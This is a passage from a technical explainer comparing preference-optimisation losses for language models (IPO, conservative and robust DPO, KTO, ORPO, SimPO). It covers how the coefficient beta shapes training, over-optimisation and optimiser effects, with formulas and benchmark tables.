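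A fixed target also has drawbacks. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO can reach zero loss on a pair and still leave the rejected response more probable, if the reference model favours that response by more than the target margin. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 5 nats, which is small compared with the log-probability of a whole response (−300 for 300 tokens at an average of one nat per token). *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls only the difference between the two responses, not how far each one moves from the reference. Both can still become less probable, so IPO doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. IPO also remains sensitive to the mix of pairs. In a small synthetic example in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), one of three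 pairs appeared ten times as often as each of the other two, and both DPO and IPO ranked the responses in the wrong order.

An IPO beta copied from a paper may need adjusting, because software can compute the margin differently. The published loss sums log-probabilities over the tokens of each response, but Hugging Face's TRL library averages them, according to the 2024 version of its *TRL documentation*. With averaging, a beta of 0.1 sets a target of 5 nats per token. For two responses of 300 tokens each, a total target of 5 nats would require a beta of about 30.

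### Wrong labels

Conservative DPO also gives the margin a finite target, but it does so by assuming that some labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20% to 40%, for both human and model annotators. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels is wrong, one can train on each pair in both directions, with weights to match:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta) - \varepsilon \log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$$

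Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, credit this loss to a 2023 proposal by Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO. DPO weights each pair's gradient by the probability that the model gives to the wrong ordering, and conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from that weight. The example pair in the previous section had a weight of 0.43 after its margin reached 3, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.33. The weight then reaches zero when the model gives the recorded ordering a probability of 90%, which at $\beta = 0.1$ takes a margin of about 22 nats. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, it takes a margin of only 8.5 nats.

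The drawback is bias. Averaged over random label errors, the conservative loss does not equal the DPO loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues derive a corrected version, robust DPO, which does:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The sign of the second term is reversed, so the correction works in the opposite direction. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the weight on every pair, or 0.125 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Pairs with wrong labels still move the model the wrong way, but the extra weight on the correctly labelled majority makes up for this on average. However, if each pair has only one label, the robust loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which IPO was meant to prevent.

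Chowdhury and colleagues randomly flipped labels in film-review data and in Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO performed significantly worse at high error rates, and robust DPO performed better than both DPO and conservative DPO. Their theory assumes that every label has the same known chance of being wrong. In practice, users have to tune $\varepsilon$, and real mistakes are presumably more common when two responses are close in quality.

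### Single responses instead of pairs

Many products collect feedback on one answer at a time, such as a thumbs up or down, and DPO can't use it directly. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, an account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let $u$ be the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of a response. The loss for one response is

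$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - u))\big] & \text{if it is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. A policy that crudely raises the probability of good responses also increases its KL divergence, so $u - z_0$ doesn't improve. Because sampling from the policy to measure $z_0$ would be slow, the trainer pairs each prompt with a response to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. The constants $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can compensate for having many more examples of one kind than the other.

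DPO gives almost full weight to examples that the model gets badly wrong, while KTO gives them little. KTO's gradient is largest when $u$ is near $z_0$ and fades in both directions, so a response marked good has little effect if the policy assigns it an extremely low probability. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also keeps the model from learning from hard examples that are labeled correctly. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on clean, consistent pairs and KTO on noisy or contradictory ones. To reduce underfitting, they suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data.

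Splitting each preference pair into one good and one bad response allows KTO to be compared with DPO on the same data. In one comparison, the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, was trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch with each method. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the SFT model scored 39.0%, DPO 40.0% and KTO 53.5%. KTO still scored 50.0% when trained on only one response from each pair. The differences on a general-knowledge test and a coding test were under one point. In another test, GPT-4 compared the answers of Mistral-7B models with those in the dataset. DPO won 60.0% of the time and KTO 65.2%, each with a margin of error of nearly four points, so KTO's lead on this test is less certain.

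With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good responses. KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times that of DPO, so using one rate for both can skew a comparison.

### Training without a reference model

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines SFT and preference training in a single stage. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began with a flaw in SFT. They fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses of a dialogue dataset, and the rejected responses became more probable too. Both kinds share a general style, which SFT reinforces. ORPO adds a penalty for the rejected response:

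$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right), \qquad p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, so $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric average probabilities per token of the preferred and the rejected response. The first term is the SFT loss. The second raises the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Hong and colleagues used values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. The SFT term is similar to the one that countered likelihood displacement in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues. The loss has no beta and no term that measures drift from the starting model.

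The early results favoured ORPO, but the baselines were weak. With Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), ORPO won 71.8% of comparisons on the first version of AlpacaEval, and SFT followed by DPO won 50.6%. With Llama 2, the outputs of Hong and colleagues' own DPO model were too poor to evaluate, which suggests a failed training run. The best ORPO model scored 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 11.0% for Zephyr, a successful DPO model built on Mistral 7B, with an error of about one point on each figure.

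### Why length matters, and how SimPO corrects for it

The implicit reward in DPO is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01 nats, a 100-token response gains 1 nat and a 300-token response gains 3. Because judges tend to favour length, the preferred response in a pair is often the longer one. Training can then develop a length bias, widening many margins by making long responses slightly more probable in general, whether or not they are better.

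Subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes part of the effect of length, because that log-probability also grows in magnitude with length. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured how strongly a response's average log-probability per token correlated with its length on held-out data. The rank correlation was 0.82 after training on plain summed log-probabilities, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after their own method, close to the SFT model's figure.

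A bias in scoring does not necessarily make the model write longer answers. In the Llama-3-8B-Instruct experiments of Meng and colleagues, the average lengths of DPO's and SimPO's answers differed by less than 1%, and both were slightly shorter than the starting model's. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues ran DPO on models that had not been through SFT, the answers became much longer, and the models rambled and invented entire conversations.

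One remedy, R-DPO, adds a multiple of the length difference $|y_w| - |y_l|$ to the quantity inside the sigmoid. A preferred response that is longer then starts with a lead, so the model learns less from that pair. SimPO makes a larger change. It divides each log-probability by the response's length, drops the reference model and adds a target $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

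Meng and colleagues argue that average log-probability is close to what guides a model when it generates text, whereas the DPO reward depends on a reference model that isn't used in generation. The two measures often disagree. In almost half of the UltraFeedback pairs that a DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-probability. The scale of beta also changes, because per-token averages are much smaller than sums. Meng and colleagues recommend values between 2.0 and 2.5, with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5.

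Suppose the preferred response in the worked pair has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −100 under the reference model, while the rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −45. DPO and IPO use $\beta = 0.1$, and SimPO uses $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| | Before training | Preferred up 2, rejected down 1 | Preferred down 1, rejected down 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
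| IPO loss | 25 | 4 | 4 |
| Preferred response, log-probability per token | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.01 |
| Rejected response, log-probability per token | −0.90 | −0.92 | −0.98 |
| SimPO loss | 1.463 | 1.402 | 1.357 |

At a margin of 3, the gradient of the IPO loss with respect to the margin has fallen to 40% of its initial size, because the margin is close to its target of 5. In DPO, the gradient is still at 85%. The model already ranks the pair correctly by DPO's measure but not by SimPO's, because the rejected response still has the higher log-probability per token. The SimPO loss therefore remains above 0.693, its value when the preferred response leads by exactly the target. In SimPO, a one-nat change in log-probability also counts twice as much on the 50-token response as on the 100-token one. This gives the last column the lowest SimPO loss even though both responses have become less probable,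 so length normalisation does not prevent displacement either.

The SimPO loss continues to fall beyond its target $\gamma$, whereas the IPO loss is lowest at its target. In experiments by Meng and colleagues, reward accuracy improved steadily as $\gamma$ increased, but the win rate rose and then fell. Length normalisation mattered more than $\gamma$. For a Mistral 7B model, removing length normalisation cut the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. Setting $\gamma$ to zero cut the win rate to 16.8%.

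SimPO drops the reference model, which reduced running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation. A DPO trainer that computes the reference log-probabilities separately can save as much memory. Without a reference model, SimPO relies on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting. This was enough in Meng and colleagues' experiments, but they warn that a SimPO model could in principle reach a low loss while its output degenerates.

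| Method | Data | Reference model | What beta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Multiplies the margin |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Sets the target margin, $1/(2\beta)$ |
| Conservative DPO | Pairs, plus an assumed error rate | Yes | Multiplies the margin; together with the error rate, sets its target |
| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad | Yes | Sets how quickly the loss levels off away from the reference point |
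| ORPO | Pairs | No | Absent; $\lambda$ weights the comparison against SFT |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Multiplies the difference in log-probability per token |

### Whether any variant beats DPO

No variant reliably beats a well-tuned DPO across models, tasks and measures. SimPO has the strongest claim on chat benchmarks, and it rests mainly on tests by its own developers. Meng and colleagues compared it with eight other methods and tuned the settings of each. They used two models in two set-ups. In the "base" set-up, they ran SFT themselves and then trained on UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" set-up, they started from a released chat model, had it write five new responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and let a reward model pick the best and the worst. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were as follows:

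| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, base | Llama 3 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT or starting model | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 20.3% | 14.4% | 35.6% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 24.5% | 14.2% | 33.1% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 24.5% | 12.2% | 28.5% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 27.3% | 17.6% | 41.1% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

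SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points, while IPO, KTO and ORPO trailed DPO in every column. The order was less stable on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical requests. There, SimPO's lead over DPO ranged from 1.2 to 7.5 points, IPO beat DPO with the Llama base model, and ORPO beat DPO with the Mistral instruct model. KTO had a large advantage on school mathematics in the tests by Ethayarajh and colleagues, but it showed no similar advantage in these chat results. The ranking of losses therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the tuning.

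A more recent comparison covers fewer variants but comes from researchers who had not invented any of them. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how well preferences learned in one domain carry over to another, using DPO, KTO, ORPO and two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. In one task, models learned from preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and then summarised news articles. In the other, they learned from answers to engineering questions and then answered questions about cooking. GPT-5-nano judged each output against a human-written reference.

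The table shows the summarisation win rates for Llama-3.1-8B. The SFT stage used either Reddit data alone or a mixture of Reddit and news, and the preference data came from Reddit in both cases.

| Method | Reddit SFT: Reddit | Reddit SFT: news | Mixed SFT: Reddit | Mixed SFT: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 61.6% | 57.3% |
| DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 87.7% | 68.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 60.9% | 55.4% |
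| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 60.8% | 57.0% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 67.9% | 60.7% |

DPO did best on Reddit whether or not the SFT data included news. After SFT on Reddit alone, little of its gain carried over to news, where KTO was almost 13 points better and both reinforcement learning methods were at least 20 points better. Adding news to the SFT data raised DPO's news score by 30 points and put it ahead of every other method. The losses differed little on the question-answering task. After SFT on engineering answers, the five Llama models won between 58.1% and 62.0% of comparisons on cooking questions, and the model with SFT alone won 60.1%.

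After Olmo-3-7B had SFT on Reddit alone, DPO and KTO lowered its Reddit win rate by about two points, while ORPO raised it from 43.1% to 67.3%. After mixed SFT, DPO reached 87.8%, KTO 77.4% and ORPO 65.1%. Such large reversals suggest that the settings were a problem and that some runs had barely trained. Karouzos and colleagues trained all the models with LoRA and used a single learning rate for DPO, KTO and ORPO, which probably put KTO at a disadvantage. Their results therefore compare the methods at one common setting and do not show what each can achieve when tuned. They did not test IPO, conservative DPO or SimPO.

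Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how one adapts a model to the new domain matters more than the choice of loss. Their best news results came from synthetic data, which used summaries by a 70-billion-parameter model as the preferred responses and the original reference summaries as the rejected ones. On this data, Llama's news win rate was 78.5% with DPO, 82.4% with ORPO and 83.0% with KTO. Plain SFT on the larger model's summaries reached 83.4%. However, when asked for several summaries of the same article, these models wrote nearly the same one each time.

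## What the coefficient beta controls

In the RLHF objective, beta is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of KL divergence. Under the optimal policy, if one response's reward is higher than another's by $\Delta r$, its margin over the other is $\Delta r/\beta$. The table applies this to two responses with a reward gap of 1, when the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Beta | Optimal margin | Probability of the better response | KL divergence |
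|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 nat | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 2 nats | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | over 99.9% | 0.69 nats |

With only two responses, the KL divergence can't exceed 0.693 nats, its value when the policy always gives the better one. At $\beta = 0.1$ the divergence is already close to that limit, so a smaller beta would change very little. The divergence can be far larger for a language model. A policy that always wrote one response with a reference log-probability of −100 would have a KL divergence of 100 nats.

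Beta has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling both leaves the optimal policy unchanged. DPO has no separate reward model to set that scale, so it uses the Bradley-Terry convention that a reward gap of 1 means annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) makes this convention explicit by writing the coefficient in the DPO loss as $\beta = k/s$, where $k$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $s$ measures how noisy the annotators' choices are. Preference pairs reveal only this ratio, so a beta of 0.1 can represent a weak KL penalty with consistent annotators or a stronger one with noisy annotators.

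### Why DPO does not enforce the trade-off

Under ideal conditions, DPO reaches the same optimum as RLHF. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer the first response in a pair, and the dataset contains many of their labels for that pair. The average DPO loss is then lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.73$, which gives a margin $m$ of $1/\beta$, as in the table.

With one label per pair, or with unanimous labels, the loss has no such minimum at any beta, a problem IPO was designed to fix. Beta then sets only how fast the loss flattens as the margin grows. The model gives the recorded ordering a probability of 95% at a margin of 29 nats when $\beta = 0.1$ and 294 nats when $\beta = 0.01$. A smaller beta therefore still tends to allow more drift, but the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps or the limits of the network determine where the drift ends.

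Changing beta also can't stop the policy from drifting towards responses outside the dataset, as in the earlier example with responses A, B and C, because beta only multiplies the margins of recorded pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained a small recurrent network on a toy task with a single preference pair, using betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that uses a hinge loss, all moved a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data. The pattern was similar at every beta, although the DPO runs were noisy.

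### Sweeps of beta on 7-billion-parameter models

The untuned beta of 0.1 from the first DPO experiments became a common default. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested smaller values. They started from the SFT versions of two chat models, Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) and Tulu 2 (built on Llama 2 7B), and trained each for three epochs on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. The win rates below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Ranking accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparison to the reference model.

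| Beta | Mistral-7B, win rate | Mistral-7B, ranking accuracy | Tulu-2-7B, win rate | Tulu-2-7B, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.6% | 43.5% | 8.5% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 49.5% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 51.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 54.4% | 10.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 60.5% | 7.9% | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 70.4% | Degenerate text | 68.0% |

The best values of beta were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tulu, five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 had used. The gain over 0.1 was about two points for Mistral and one for Tulu. A one-point difference on this benchmark could easily be noise, but setting beta too low clearly did more harm in these runs than setting it too high. Tulu fell below its starting point at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005.

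Ranking accuracy rose steadily as beta fell, even where the win rate collapsed. When the reference model favours the rejected response, training has to push the margin past the reference model's gap before the policy prefers the chosen one, and a smaller beta lets the margin grow that far. Accuracy measured with the implicit reward barely changed with beta, staying between 72% and 77% for Mistral and between 75% and 78% for Tulu. The Tulu model that wrote degenerate text still ranked 75% of pairs correctly by its implicit reward, so this failure does not show up in reward accuracy. The researchers suspect that extreme changes in the probabilities of individual tokens cause it, because a smaller beta left more tokens with probabilities far from the reference model's.

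Tuning beta can also change which method performs better. With its best beta, DPO outperformed ORPO in these tests, whereas ORPO's developers had reported the opposite. A stronger reference model also improved the results, but only if it was similar to the model being trained.

The best beta also depends on the data, so a value tuned on one dataset may be a poor choice for another. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. One kept the original rejected responses, which are often close in quality to the preferred ones. The other replaced them with responses from a Pythia SFT model, which made the gap in quality much larger. On the close pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the pairs with a large gap, raising beta improved the win rate. Wu and colleagues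 suggest that close pairs are more informative and so justify larger changes to the model, while a small beta leads to overfitting on pairs with a large gap.

### Over-optimisation

The drop in win rate at small betas resembles a known problem in RLHF. When a policy maximises an imperfect reward model, the true reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) credits this pattern to a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, and examines how large a KL budget to allow for a given number of preference comparisons. Both the turning point and the reward there must depend on the number of comparisons, because the comparisons determine how good the reward model is.

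DPO has no separate reward model, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same hump in their 2024 experiments. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven betas each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As beta fell and KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then declined. A formula from the earlier work on reward models described the curve well:

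$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The win rate peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula for $R$ had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well. The evidence that the win rate rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

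Over-optimisation often began before the models had seen all the data once. Most runs with a small beta reached their best win rate after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence continued to rise. Stopping training early, like raising beta, could therefore limit over-optimisation. The smallest model drifted furthest at a given beta and performed worst. The largest was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed almost none.

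IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did at the same beta, though the two aren't quite comparable because beta sets a target margin in IPO and a slope in DPO. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so longer answers can't fully explain the problem. Neither the DPO loss nor reward accuracy was closely related to the win rate, which agrees with the results for Tulu.

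Some likelihood displacement, the drop in the probability of preferred responses described earlier, seems to be a normal part of DPO training. When the researchers plotted the win rate against this drop instead of the KL divergence, the win rate again rose to a peak and then fell.

Win rates also may not reveal the drawbacks of weaker regularisation. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, then asked them to answer from the opposite perspective. The more weakly a model was regularised towards its starting point, the less able it was to do this, both with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and with RLHF on Llama 3.1.

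Most failures came from not recognising which answer matched the requested view, and refusals accounted for only a small share. Further training on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the model's default behaviour. The training data were deliberately one-sided, so the effect is probably weaker in models trained on many kinds of preferences. (In their notation a larger beta means a weaker KL penalty, the reverse of the usual convention.)

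### Beta also changes the size of each update

The gradient of the DPO loss contains beta twice. For a single pair, its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial m} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The beta in front of the sigmoid scales the whole update, and the beta inside it sets how quickly the update shrinks as the margin grows. At the start of training the margin is zero and the derivative is $-\beta/2$, so cutting beta by a factor of ten also cuts the first step by a factor of ten. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes each weight by the gradient times the learning rate, that has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

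Kruzhilov tested the consequences of this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, with LoRA on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. All runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.0002. The gradients measured at the first step were proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. Drift was almost zero at a very small beta, peaked at an intermediate value and then fell again. If beta only controlled the KL constraint, the smallest values should have produced the most drift.

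A simple stopping condition explains the shape. Assume that training on a pair effectively ends when the derivative falls below some threshold $\tau$, which stands for the combined effect of noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau$ and solving for the margin gives

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

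If beta is at most $2\tau$, the derivative is at or below the threshold when training starts, so training hardly changes the model. Above $2\tau$, the final margin rises quickly, peaks at about $\beta = 4.6\tau$ and then declines, because with a larger beta the derivative falls to the threshold at a smaller margin. The table compares the formula with the HelpSteer3 results, using $\tau = 0.0006$, which Kruzhilov estimated from where the peak occurs.

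| Beta | KL divergence per token | Mean margin on held-out pairs | Margin from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 nats | 16 nats | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 nats | 28 nats | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 nats | 122 nats | 424 nats |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 nats | 152 nats | 461 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.54 nats | 75 nats | 275 nats |
| 0.02 | 0.29 nats | 45 nats | 174 nats |
| 0.075 | 0.07 nats | 22 nats | 64 nats |
| 0.3 | 0.01 nats | 12 nats | 21 nats |

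The formula gives an upper limit for one isolated pair, so the measured averages are lower. They stay at roughly a quarter to a third of the limit for betas between 0.002 and 0.075, so the formula gets the shape of the curve about right. It is less accurate at the ends of the range. At $\beta = 0.001$ it predicts no movement, but the model drifted by 0.35 nats per token. The threshold was also fitted to the same runs, so the agreement is only a consistency check.

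These drifts are large. At 0.83 nats per token, a 300-token response has a KL divergence of about 250 nats. All of Kruzhilov's experiments used LoRA on models with at most 4 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the peak appears in the same place under full fine-tuning.

Beta also multiplies the gradient in the DPO variants KTO and SimPO. In IPO, another variant, the derivative at the start of training is $-1/\beta$, so lowering beta makes the first updates larger instead of smaller.

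### How far AdamW hides the effect

Most people who train language models use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser, and at ordinary betas it cancels the factor in front of the gradient almost completely. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If $\bar{h}$ and $\bar{v}$ are these averages for the gradient without its factor of beta, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the change in a weight is

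$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\,\bar{h}}{\beta\sqrt{\bar{v}} + \epsilon} = -\eta\,\frac{\bar{h}}{\sqrt{\bar{v}} + \epsilon/\beta}$$

The constant $\epsilon$, usually $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. When beta is large enough, $\epsilon/\beta$ is negligible and beta cancels out of the update. When beta is extremely small, $\epsilon/\beta$ dominates the denominator and the update is proportional to beta, as in SGD.

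Kruzhilov estimated the crossover point from two training logs. It was about 0.00001 for one model and 0.0000007 for the other at the start of training, and it fell at least tenfold as the gradients grew. The usual range for beta, 0.01 to 0.2, is far above both estimates. In AdamW runs on UltraFeedback, the model stayed close to the reference with betas of 0.000001 and below, but clearly learned with a beta of 0.001. Gradient clipping or a larger $\epsilon$ would raise the crossover point.

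This also explains why Rafailov and colleagues saw drift increase as beta fell, because their optimiser, RMSProp, rescales gradients much as Adam does.

### Losses at different betas are not comparable

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at $\beta = 0.01$ and a margin of 50 nats at $\beta = 0.02$ both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far, as measured by the margin.

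Kruzhilov produced the same effect in real training runs. On UltraFeedback, one run used a beta of 0.01 and a second used a beta of 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses stayed within about 0.005 of each other from the end of the first epoch. After six epochs, the KL divergence was 0.81 nats per token in the first run and 0.28 in the second. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with a Qwen model as the judge, were 48.6% and 62.4%. The validation losses were too close to show that the second run was better.

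Agreement this close isn't guaranteed. In a similar test on Anthropic's dialogue data, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03, while the KL divergences differed by a factor of two to three. To compare runs with different betas, one can measure the KL divergence or the margin directly, or compute a validation loss with the same beta for every run.

Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the DPO loss by beta and subtracting a constant so that it starts at zero:

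$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1 + e^{-\beta m}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}}{\partial m} = -\sigma(-\beta m)$$

For any positive beta, the same policies minimise this loss and the original one. The first update no longer depends on beta, and the margin given by the stopping condition is now proportional to $1/\beta$ and has no peak. The two policies with equal DPO losses of 0.313 would have normalised losses of −38 and −19. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches $-m/2$, which is linear in $m$. Training then gives every pair the same weight, however well the model already ranks it. Kruzhilov found this limiting case less stable than the runs with a positive beta.

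Normalising the loss makes beta easier to tune but does not produce a better model. With SGD, the normalised loss should behave exactly like DPO with a rescaled learning rate. In eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3, the average length-controlled win rate was 54.7% for DPO and 55.5% for the normalised loss, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### Whether a larger beta strengthens or weakens training

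Papers on DPO describe beta in opposite ways. Wu and colleagues write that lower values lead to more aggressive updates. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *SP²DPO* that larger values enforce stronger updates, while smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference model. Each description is right for some margins $m$. The table gives the size of the derivative, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, for three betas.

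| Margin | Beta 0.03 | Beta 0.1 | Beta 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 10 nats | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 50 nats | 0.005 | 0.0007 | below 0.000001 |

At a margin of zero, the largest beta gives an update ten times as strong as the smallest. At a margin of 10 nats the two updates are about equal, and at 50 nats only the smallest beta still has much effect. Differentiating the expression with respect to beta shows that raising beta strengthens a pair's update while beta times the margin is below about 1.28, and weakens it above that. At this turning point, the model gives the recorded ordering a probability of 78%.

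The effect of beta depends on the optimiser and on whether all pairs share the same beta. With AdamW and one beta for the whole run, the factor of beta in front of the gradient cancels. A larger beta then makes updates fade sooner, which usually keeps the model closer to the reference. With SGD and a very small beta, the factor in front dominates, so raising beta increases drift from the reference.

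AdamW rescales the combined gradient of all the pairs, so if each pair has its own beta, AdamW can't cancel the differences. Pairs with a larger beta then have more influence early in training, as He and colleagues intend, and less once the model ranks them confidently.

### Changing beta after training

One can approximate the effect of a different beta without training again. The technique, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), dates from 2024, and Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, restate its main result. The optimal policy for a given beta, $\pi^*_\beta$, is the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so this exponential is proportional to $\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Replacing beta by $\beta/\lambda$ raises that exponential to the power $\lambda$, so

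$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi^*_\beta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\lambda} = \pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}$$

The reward has disappeared, and the new policy depends only on the two models. The result is exact for whole responses, but using it directly would mean summing over all possible responses. DeRa instead applies it one token at a time. A model's scores for the possible next tokens are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If $f_\beta$ and $f_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the logits of the trained and the reference model, DeRa samples the next token from

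$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda f_\beta + (1-\lambda) f_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

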